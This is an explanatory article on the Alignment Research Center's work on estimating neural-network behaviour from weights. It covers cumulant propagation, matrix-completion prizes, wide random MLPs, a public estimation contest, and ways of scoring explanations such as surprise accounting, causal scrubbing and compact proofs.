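This sensible formula is not accurate in the technical sense. The regression formula is, but its estimates are sometimes absurd. For a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, it gives a negative estimate, even though a sum of products of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. One could patch the regression formula for such cases, but the researchers found no natural way to do so and keep it accurate.

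Accuracy also depends on the distribution $D$, and there is no obvious way to choose one when estimating a single quantity. The authors gave up on accuracy for these reasons, but still believed that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable in some formal sense. In October 2024, they had no estimator and no version of this principle that satisfied them.

By then, ARC had become interested in a more direct approach to neural networks, which it called activation modelling. This approach trains a statistical model of the intermediate values inside a network and uses that model as the explanation. The simplest version fits a bell-shaped distribution to each layer in turn. ARC thought this was far too crude to explain arbitrary behaviour, so it needed a richer class of models and a training objective that would lead to good explanations.

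## How can a network's average output be estimated from its weights alone?

One way to estimate a network's average output without running it is to fit a bell curve to each layer's activations. This involves starting with a few statistics of the input, calculating how each layer changes them, and reading off the average at the output. ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence proposed a family of such methods, which are still ARC's most concrete example of a heuristic argument about a network.

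ARC mostly studies these methods on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of network. Suppose each layer has $n$ neurons. A layer multiplies the $n$ numbers it receives by an $n \times n$ matrix $W$ of weights, then applies an activation function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network's inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, for one particular set of weights.

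### Means, then covariances

Mean propagation keeps two numbers for each neuron, its mean and its variance. Multiplying by the weights turns the vector of means $\mu$ into $W\mu$, which is exact. For the variances, the method presumes that the neurons are independent, so neuron $i$ gets a variance of $\sum_j W_{ij}^2 \sigma_j^2$. To get past the ReLU, it also presumes that each value $Z$ follows a bell curve, because then

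$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal value falls below $t$, and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$. A similar formula gives the new variance. All this takes about as much computation as running the network on one or two inputs.

Ignoring the relationships between neurons can cause large errors, though. Let $x$ be a standard normal value, and suppose that one neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and another outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each has a mean of about 0.399, so assuming independence gives an estimate of about 0.159 for the mean of their product. But at most one of them is positive for any $x$, so the product is always 0. The covariance, which is the mean of the product minus the product of the means, is about $-0.159$, and adding it to the estimate gives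 the correct mean of 0.

Covariance propagation stores the whole $n \times n$ matrix $C$ of covariances, with the variances on its diagonal. Multiplying by the weights turns $C$ into $WCW^{\mathsf T}$, again exactly. This takes about $2n^3$ multiplications, so at width 256 it costs as much as running roughly 500 inputs through the layer. At the ReLU, the method treats the neurons as jointly normal and discards any other information about their distribution. If two neurons have covariance $c$ before the ReLU, their covariance afterwards is

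$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,a_k b_k\,c^k,$$

where $a_k$ depends only on the first neuron's mean and variance, and $b_k$ only on the second's.

In the example, the values before the ReLU are $x$ and $-x$, so $c = -1$. The series begins $-0.25 + 0.080 + 0 + 0.007$, and its full sum is $-0.159$. The series converges slowly because $x$ and $-x$ are as strongly correlated as two values can be. In a wide network with random weights, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.06 at width 256. Its powers shrink quickly, so a few terms are enough.

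The covariance matters even to someone who only wants averages. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs, which gives $|x|$, and then applies its own ReLU. Since $|x|$ is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing, and the true mean is 0.798. An estimator that sees only a mean and a variance doesn't know this. It imagines a bell curve that extends below zero, cuts off that part, and gets a mean that is too high:

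| Statistics carried forward | Estimated mean of the new neuron |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.871 |
| Also the covariance | 0.824 |
| Also the third cumulant (first correction only) | 0.802 |
| True value | 0.798 |

Assuming the terms are independent gives their sum a variance of 0.682, but the true variance is 0.363. Including the covariance corrects the variance, but the bell curve still has the wrong shape, because the sum, $|x|$, has a long tail on only one side.

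### Higher cumulants

Cumulants describe what the mean and covariance leave out. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. The third-order cumulant of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ is the average product of their deviations from their means, and for a single variable it measures how lopsided the distribution is. At fourth order, one takes the average product of four deviations and subtracts what the covariances alone would predict:

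$$\mathbb{E}[WXYZ] - \mathbb{E}[WX]\,\mathbb{E}[YZ] - \mathbb{E}[WY]\,\mathbb{E}[XZ] - \mathbb{E}[WZ]\,\mathbb{E}[XY],$$

for variables with mean zero. Every cumulant above the second order is zero for a normal distribution. Cumulant propagation chooses a maximum order $K$, keeps all the cumulants up to that order, and presumes that the rest are zero.

The linear step is again exact. For third-order cumulants it is

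$$\kappa'_{ijk} = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia} W_{jb} W_{kc}\,\kappa_{abc}.$$

At the ReLU, a longer version of the covariance series gives each output cumulant as a sum of products of input cumulants, and the algorithm keeps only some of the terms. The problem is the amount of memory and computation this takes. A layer of width $n$ has about $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$, and multiplying them by the weights takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. At width 256, there are more than four billion fourth-order cumulants, or about 180 million if those that are equal by symmetry are stored only once.

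### The matrix completion prizes

In 2023 ARC was looking for a way to save computation at second order. Suppose a layer with weight matrix $A$ receives $n$ independent inputs of variance 1. The covariance matrix of its outputs is $AA^{\mathsf T}$. Each entry takes $n$ multiplications, so computing only the $m$ entries that seem important takes $nm$ multiplications. The estimator then has to fill in the other entries. Setting them to zero can imply that some combination of neurons has negative variance, as happened with $X - 2Y + Z$ in the earlier discussion of maximum entropy. A matrix $B$ is positive semidefinite (PSD) if $v^{\mathsf T} B v \geq 0$ for every vector $v$, which means that it never implies a negative variance.

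In May 2023 the Alignment Research Center, in *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions:

1. Given $m$ entries of a matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm tell in time of about $nm$ whether any PSD matrix contains them?
2. Given $A$ and $m$ entries of $AA^{\mathsf T}$, can an algorithm find some PSD matrix that agrees with those entries, also in time of about $nm$?

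The second question has a solution, since $AA^{\mathsf T}$ is PSD, but computing $AA^{\mathsf T}$ in full takes too long. A proof that the task is impossible under a standard assumption would also have won the contest. The rules allowed slightly negative variances, down to $-\varepsilon$, but ARC wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so that each extra digit of precision would add a little time rather than multiply the total.

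Nobody solved either problem. ARC paid three partial prizes of $500 each, to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis, and Shalev Ben-David for connecting the question to a known matrix norm. In a comment on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, Stavrianos argued that the first question probably involves finding the smallest eigenvalue of a sparse matrix, and doubted that the logarithmic dependence on precision was possible. ARC came to a similar view in *Matrix completion prize results*, but guessed that a polynomial dependence might be achievable. Angell (2024) then presented solutions with this weaker dependence in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*.

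The failure led ARC to require less of a heuristic estimator. A related result by Eric Neyman also supported this change. He had proved that, even when given a general proof that $f(x)$ is never negative, no fast estimator can meet ARC's other requirements and guarantee a non-negative estimate for every $x$, unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which would be very surprising. Under the weaker requirement, the estimator may fill in the covariance matrix in a way that implies a negative variance in some unexamined direction. But if someone supplies a proof that the variance in a particular direction is non-negative, the estimate for that direction must be non-negative too. This is a retreat from ARC's 2022 position, but it may be harmless if the directions that matter are few enough to check.

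### Wide random networks

For networks with random weights, ARC found that a method that computes the whole covariance matrix is still more efficient than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$, a standard way to initialize a ReLU network. The paper compares its method with Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on $N$ random inputs and averages the outputs. The mean squared error of sampling is $1/N$ times the variance of the output.

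Covariance propagation for networks predates the paper, and formulas for the mean and variance after a ReLU go back at least to 1999. The paper adds a version for every order $K$ and analyses its errors. That analysis led to two changes in the algorithm. First, when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, as in a variance, the series converges slowly at any width, just as it did for $x$ and $-x$, so the algorithm calculates these cumulants from powers of the activation function instead. Second, when $K$ is odd, the algorithm also carries one number that summarises the next order up, such as the sum of all the variances when $K = 1$. Without these changes, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider.

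A third change saves time. From third order up, one can store the highest cumulants as combinations of smaller arrays, which cuts the cost by a factor of about $n$ without changing the answer. Leaving out constants and the effect of depth, the methods compare as follows:

| Order $K$ | Cost, in runs of the network | Squared error | Squared error of sampling at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1/n$ | 1 |
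| 2 | $n$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |
| 3, factorized | $n$ | $1/n^3$ | $1/n$ |
| 4, factorized | $n^2$ | $1/n^4$ | $1/n^2$ |

The theorem has to cover every target error, including those slightly smaller than one order can achieve, which require the next order. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. The basic algorithm matches this, and the factorized one takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is no larger than about $1/n^2$. The guarantee applies to the average over random weights, at a fixed depth, as the width grows. It also assumes a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proof to general activation functions.

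Their experiments do use ReLU. They tested widths from 4 to 256, depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and orders from 1 to 4. To estimate the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized algorithms did about 1,000 times better than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With 4 hidden layers, they did around 10 to 100 times better, and in some cases over 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, did only 1 to 10 times better. Results were similar with GELU and tanh, two other activation functions.

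With 8 hidden layers, the fourth-order algorithm did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the depth and $n$ is the width, so extra width should make up for extra depth. They don't know whether any method of this kind can match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the target error goes to zero. In narrow networks, a higher-order algorithm can give a worse estimate. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but most of the running time of ARC's code comes from small steps that add little to that count.

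For ARC's purposes, the test on rare events may matter more than the tests on averages. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. With $N$ samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below $1/N$. The third-order algorithm, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, had a relative error of under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every other method they tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that.

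They also used these estimates to train a "student" MLP of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, by gradient descent on an estimated loss with no sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns.

### Products of many random factors

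Cumulant propagation alternates between two kinds of step. One works out the consequences of the next operation, and the other simplifies the result before it grows out of hand. The Alignment Research Center, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, calls any method of this form a deduction–projection estimator, and applies it to averages of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[F(c_1, x)\,F(c_2, x)\cdots F(c_k, x)\big],$$

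where the $c_i$ are random but known.

The probability that all $k$ neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active at once is the share of directions left when each of $k$ random planes through the origin rules out everything on one side. Each plane rules out half the directions, so independence suggests $2^{-k}$, but planes at similar angles rule out many of the same directions. ARC's method multiplies in one plane at a time and keeps a simplified description of the region that is left. It uses how the remaining planes were chosen to calculate which features of the region are likely to affect the final answer, and drops the others. In terms of linear algebra, it keeps the leading eigenfunctions of a matrix-like object built from the remaining planes' factors.

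A version of the method estimates how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a random list of logical clauses. ARC roughly matched or beat sampling in both problems, up to logarithmic factors. ARC is further behind on permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. The method seems to depend on symmetry, because without symmetry the eigenfunctions are hard to find and to use quickly.

ARC then hoped to show that analysis can always do at least slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error is $1/N$, which adds up to infinity over all budgets $N$. ARC conjectured that some estimator based on analysis always has a finite total, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimators for several problems, including random logical formulas and products of random tensors. But just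 before the paper was due to be published, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the general conjecture that counts queries instead of computing time. The team checked the counterexample in Lean, a computer proof system. It makes the original conjecture very likely false.

ARC still can't formally define what separates a "mechanistic" estimator from one that just tries inputs. It wanted the conjecture because a finite total error would have been a formal stand-in, and AI systems are much better at searching for things with a formal definition. The stand-in was imperfect, since quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often meets it too. Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample barely affects ARC's weaker conjecture, that analysis can at least match sampling. They called the person-year of work on the question a strategic mistake, because AI would predictably have had a good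 chance of settling it soon anyway.

### A public contest on depth

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows". In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, ran a public contest to find better ones. Entrants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Sampling was allowed, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely. ARC also encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to see how far the models would get.

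The warm-up networks had a width of 256 and 8 hidden layers, and the leading entries seem to have added learned corrections to ARC's third-order algorithm. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries with the help of a language model. Several of the strongest entries used the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. At least three teams independently arrived at the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. The best new attempt at cumulant propagation compressed the fourth-order cumulants into a handful of numbers. It cut the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's third-order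 algorithm, but still had about 8 times the error of a good sampling method. The first version of the census gives a likely reason. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated means, and later layers neither amplify nor damp it, so the errors accumulate over the 32 layers.

This is evidence against the methods people have found so far, and weaker evidence about the best possible ones. A depth of 32 at width 256 gives a depth-to-width ratio of 1/8, far from the wide networks the theory covers. To make cumulant propagation more competitive in Phase 2, AIcrowd and ARC chose a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16. This gives a ratio of 1/64, the same as in ARC's successful experiment with 4 hidden layers. Most of the write-ups that entrants posted on AIcrowd's forum in October and November describe forms of cumulant propagation, but the entrants who publish are not necessarily the ones winning.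 The winners were due to be announced on 15 November 2026, but the forum listed no announcement by the following day.

### Why this is only part of the base case

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so estimating the behaviour of random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder. The 2026 result covers only "(part of)" the base case, because it needs wide and fairly shallow networks. It also applies to plain MLPs with normally distributed inputs, while a language model has a more complicated architecture and takes text as input, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of text.

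The larger gap is that random networks have no structure to explain, so ARC's estimators for them take no explanation as input. Their success shows that a calculation from the weights can beat sampling, but it does not test whether anyone can find explanations. The error analysis also relies on different neurons being almost uncorrelated, but training can produce correlated pairs like $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and will do so whenever they lower the loss.

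Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. According to Winer, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), this might mean watching for structure as it appears during training and turning each piece into advice for the estimator. ARC argues for starting with random networks because it thinks trained ones still contain all the same randomness, with structure added. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour but can't account for the many small effects that remain. ARC wants to be able to account for those effects first, and if that is impossible, it wants to know early enough to give up.

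## What makes one explanation better than another?

A table of a network's output on every possible input would predict its behaviour perfectly but wouldn't explain it. ARC wants a computer to search for explanations, so it needs a scoring method that rates such a table poorly. Researchers at ARC and elsewhere have tried scoring explanations by counting bits of surprise, swapping a network's internal values to see if it still works, and proving bounds on its accuracy.

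### Surprise accounting

Jacob Hilton proposed the first of these scores in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The idea is that a good explanation makes a behaviour unsurprising without relying on many coincidences of its own:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. The first term counts the details of the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation.

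Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the total surprise of the 256 outputs is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the total surprise falls to $256 \log_2(1/0.75) = 106.25$ bits.

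The NOT gates also have a pattern. In the first layer, whenever a wire in one half has a NOT gate, its counterpart in the other half doesn't. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. As a result, the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between matching wires is $-1$ in the first layer and halves with each layer, reaching $-0.125$ at the last gate. This raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%, but the pattern takes 15 bits to state.

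Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together with the NOT pattern, this makes the bottom half the negation of the top half, so for every input, one of them is TRUE.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
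| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton had good reason to think that 23 bits was the best possible total. He had picked the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR, which fixed 23 binary choices. In general, if the total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced a behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Training selects a neural network's behaviour, so ARC expects to have to build the explanation while the model trains.

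The bit counts depend on the alternatives. The OR gate takes 1 bit to specify if the only options are AND and OR, but it would take 2 if there were four equally likely kinds of gate. A neural network has no obvious list of alternatives, and in 2024 ARC still described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details.

The example also suggests a difficulty for automated search. The perfect explanation needs the pattern of NOT gates, but that pattern improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so a search that keeps only clear improvements could easily discard it.

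ARC doubts that anyone can explain all of a model's behaviour well, and most of that behaviour is harmless. It therefore wants a score that requires a good explanation only where a failure could be catastrophic. For events too rare to find by sampling, ARC has considered scores other than surprise accounting.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation influenced by the ideas of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a way to test explanations by experiment. Christiano, writing for ARC in November 2022, called this method another plausible way to formalise "explanation", but expected it to run into similar difficulties.

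A hypothesis about how a network works implies that some of the network's internal values are interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron only registers whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then the neuron's value on an input that starts with 5 should work as well on an input that starts with 8. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, using values from randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

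Redwood tried this on a small transformer that checks whether strings of parentheses are balanced. The researchers believed that two of its components compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses and check that the string starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They then added more detailed claims about how these components work. With details about the first two, the explanation preserved 88% of the network's performance, where 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. With details about the third, it preserved 84%, and with both sets, 72%.

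They also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated phrases. The simplest hypothesis recovered 35% of the model's performance, and a corrected one recovered 86%.

Hilton's circuit shows how causal scrubbing differs from surprise accounting. If the hypothesis is "the last gate is an OR, and the two halves are unrelated", each half can be given a different random input, and the output will be TRUE at least 75% of the time. The full explanation, in which one half negates the other, scores 100%. But a hypothesis that treats the whole circuit as a sealed box also scores 100%, because swapping one complete input for another never changes the output. Causal scrubbing tests the claims in a hypothesis but doesn't reward the hypothesis for making them, whereas surprise accounting would leave the sealed box at 256 bits of surprise.

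Causal scrubbing can also miss false claims. If two features always occur together in the data, it can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. ARC most wants to separate "the diamond is there" from "the cameras show a diamond", but the two always occur together in clean training data for the vault.

A hypothesis can even score well because it leaves something out. Some networks use a rule of thumb and have other parts that suppress it when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule does apply, the suppression only does harm. A hypothesis that ignores the suppression makes the rule look more effective than it is, which can hide that other important parts are missing from the hypothesis. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes. Cherry-picked arguments pose the same problem for ARC.

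A few months after publication, one of Redwood's researchers commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is mostly right but missing some minor factors, or that it is useless for safety. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author and possibly the same researcher, later called the method the most reasonable metric available, but thought that faithful explanations of realistic models were infeasible. Redwood stopped working on interpretability within months, partly because of these results. Shlegeris now recommends judging such methods by whether they help with some practical task.

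### Compact proofs

The strictest way to score an explanation is by the minimum accuracy it helps to prove for the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed this score, with funding from ARC, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use the explanation to design a calculation on the network's weights that returns this guaranteed minimum.

Running the network on every input always proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is extremely long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Understanding the network should make it possible to prove more than this with less work than trying every input. In Hilton's circuit, knowing that one half negates the other gives a short proof that the output is always TRUE. Knowing only that the last gate is an OR proves nothing, because an OR gate can output FALSE every time, but in surprise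 accounting this fact removes more than half of the surprise.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

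The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this explanation to different degrees. Here are four of them:

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two, with cruder approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

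Checking three numbers at a time is enough because of how attention averages its inputs. If a network of this kind gets the right answer on the relevant sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right when those numbers are mixed together. To check only two at a time, the proof groups all sufficiently small values of the third number and assumes the worst case among them.

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The length of the proof and the tightness of the guarantee are therefore both evidence of how good an explanation is, but they have different units, so it isn't always clear which of two explanations is better. Surprise accounting avoids this problem by measuring everything in bits.

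Proofs of this kind can also cover cases where exhaustive testing is impractical. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The three-number proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A network computes its attention by multiplying several matrices, each of which follows a simple pattern apart from small, apparently random deviations. These deviations have little effect in practice, but a proof that simplifies each matrix separately must allow for them combining in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. Likewise, without knowing the signs in the earlier sum of a million terms of $\pm 0.001$, one can only prove that the sum lies within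 1,000 of zero, though it is usually far closer.

Gross and colleagues could avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices in full, but that made the proof longer. They suspected that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. As one remedy, they suggested replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates like those ARC was working on.

### Is proof too strict a standard?

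Hilton argued that proofs about large networks are unworkable because it's hard to prove a *lack* of structure. For example, no one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it. A heuristic estimator can presume independence instead of proving it.

ARC tried this on the networks that pick the largest number. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the three-number proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, though an estimate offers no guarantee. The test was also fairly easy, since the three-number proof was already within five percentage points of the true accuracy.

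Later work shows that proofs can be useful for judging explanations, at least in small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of such networks, neither of which led to a useful guarantee. A new explanation that drew on both led to a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and verifying this was three times faster than checking every input.

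But even a good explanation can lead to a weak guarantee. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that adds numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. They found that each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. The approximation's actual error was 3–5%, but the lowest upper bound they could prove quickly was 48–70%, because they had no fast method for showing that overestimates cancel neighboring underestimates.

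These researchers had to write their proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activations in many layers using a shared set of features. The method gave meaningful bounds for single layers of a small language model, but not for the whole model. Even if the proofs were automated, the errors would add up from layer to layer.

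Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied formal verification to GPT-2 and other language models. Researchers often identify a model's features using a simpler stand-in trained to imitate one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far the stand-in could differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. The bounds were larger in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger differences there, so loose proofs were only part of the explanation. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to survive a change of synonyms. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since changing a single word to a synonym altered its prediction 21% of the time.

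Their verifier can't yet handle a whole model, so they checked each layer separately. All this supports ARC's view that proof is too strict for large networks, at least with current methods, but it doesn't show that heuristic explanations will do better. ARC now tests that by comparing how accurately heuristic explanations and sampling predict a network's behaviour.

### Explanations that nobody reads

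ARC allows explanations to be long. Surprise accounting counts length against an explanation, but a million-bit explanation is worthwhile if it removes two million bits of surprise. An explanation can also have many separate parts. Christiano imagined a network with a thousand different rules of thumb for predicting that an image will stay the same, and an explanation of that network would have to include them all.

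ARC doesn't require explanations to be readable. Redwood's researchers argued that much of what happens inside a powerful AI may be too complex for any human to understand. Even if readable explanations exist, finding them may be impractical. An algorithm can also check whether a diamond looks safe for the usual reason without a person understanding that reason. ARC therefore wants explanations written in mathematics rather than in words.

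A commenter on ARC's 2024 overview objected that this gives up too much. The commenter expected progress from "story-centric" work, which describes each phenomenon in terms that suit it, and saw little evidence that a general theory of independence assumptions would do better. Hilton replied that he was comfortable defending a mathematical approach in general, but was less committed to independence assumptions. He thought ARC had spent too much time on detailed requirements for estimators. He also pointed out that interpretability research had so far done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, though he considered ARC's approach unproven too.

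*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) gives conditions under which compressing a model's description leads to explanations closer to human ones. If real networks meet these conditions, a search for low-surprise explanations might also produce readable ones.

Reading an explanation provides an independent check on ARC's score. Anyone who reads the sealed-box hypothesis about Hilton's circuit can see that it explains nothing, even though it gets a perfect score in causal scrubbing. An automated search would accept it, and if the explanations were millions of bits long, nobody would notice the problem by reading them.

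## Does every surprising regularity have a short explanation?

ARC assumes that there is always an explanation to find, an idea it took from an essay about pure mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Timothy Gowers asks why mathematicians feel sure of things they can't prove. He bases his answer on the principle that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He calls this the no-coincidence principle.

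Gowers's main example is π. Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. As of 2023, nobody could even rule out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers is confident that this doesn't happen, because there would have to be a reason for it, and it's very hard to imagine one that leaves the first 62.8 trillion digits looking random and only then takes effect.

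An unlikely pattern can occur by chance and need no further explanation. Six 9s appear in a row within the first thousand digits of π, and random digits would contain a run of six identical digits about 1% of the time. Gowers finds this surprising, but not surprising enough to demand an explanation. It also matters how easy an event is to describe. The six digits starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The chance of exactly that string was one in a million, the same as for 000000, but people would have remarked only on 000000.

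An outrageous coincidence that does have a reason is

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is not a whole number, though its first twelve decimal places are all 9s. Advanced number theory expresses it as a series that begins with $640320^3 + 744$, and all the remaining terms are tiny. The series explains both why the 9s appear and why they stop. The principle that surprising regularities have explanations therefore differs from the assumption that patterns continue, because the explanation may show that the pattern ends.

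### How good is the evidence?

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano imagines a search algorithm that looks as if it should solve 1% of a set of random logic problems but solves 99% of them. He writes that in essentially every such case in the history of mathematics and physics, people have eventually understood the surprise well enough for calculation to roughly match experiment. He thinks most working mathematicians and physicists believe some version of this.

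Gowers gives the example of a self-avoiding walk, a path on a grid that never visits the same point twice. Physicists worked out that after $n$ steps the walk typically ends at a distance of about $n^{3/4}$ from where it began. Arguments of this kind can include steps that make no literal sense, such as deriving a formula for a whole number of dimensions and then letting that number shrink to zero. Experiments still agree with the answer, and mathematicians have since derived it from a plausible assumption about symmetry. Gowers adds that physicists have occasionally been confident of things that mathematicians then disproved.

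Another example comes from the primes. Below 100, 13 primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and 11 leave remainder 1. The second group doesn't take the lead until 26,861. Heuristically, the two groups should balance when the squares of primes are counted along with the primes. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so fewer primes are needed in that group. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman's February 2025 paper for the Alignment Research Center, uses this as an example of a coincidence that people understood before they could prove it. The proofs available at the time assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the primes are spread out.

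This is a good record, but it may make the principle look more reliable than it is, because mathematicians tend to study things that look as if they will make sense. The word "eventually" also makes the claim hard to refute, since anything unexplained may just need more time. Gowers offers no justification for the principle and says he finds it "rather mysterious". He also applies it only to natural statements, meaning roughly those that don't depend on arbitrary constants. A trained network has billions of numbers that look arbitrary, so ARC needs a principle that covers much less tidy objects than π.

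### A conjecture about circuits

ARC formulated one in 2023 and published it in Neyman's post. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates can all be run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

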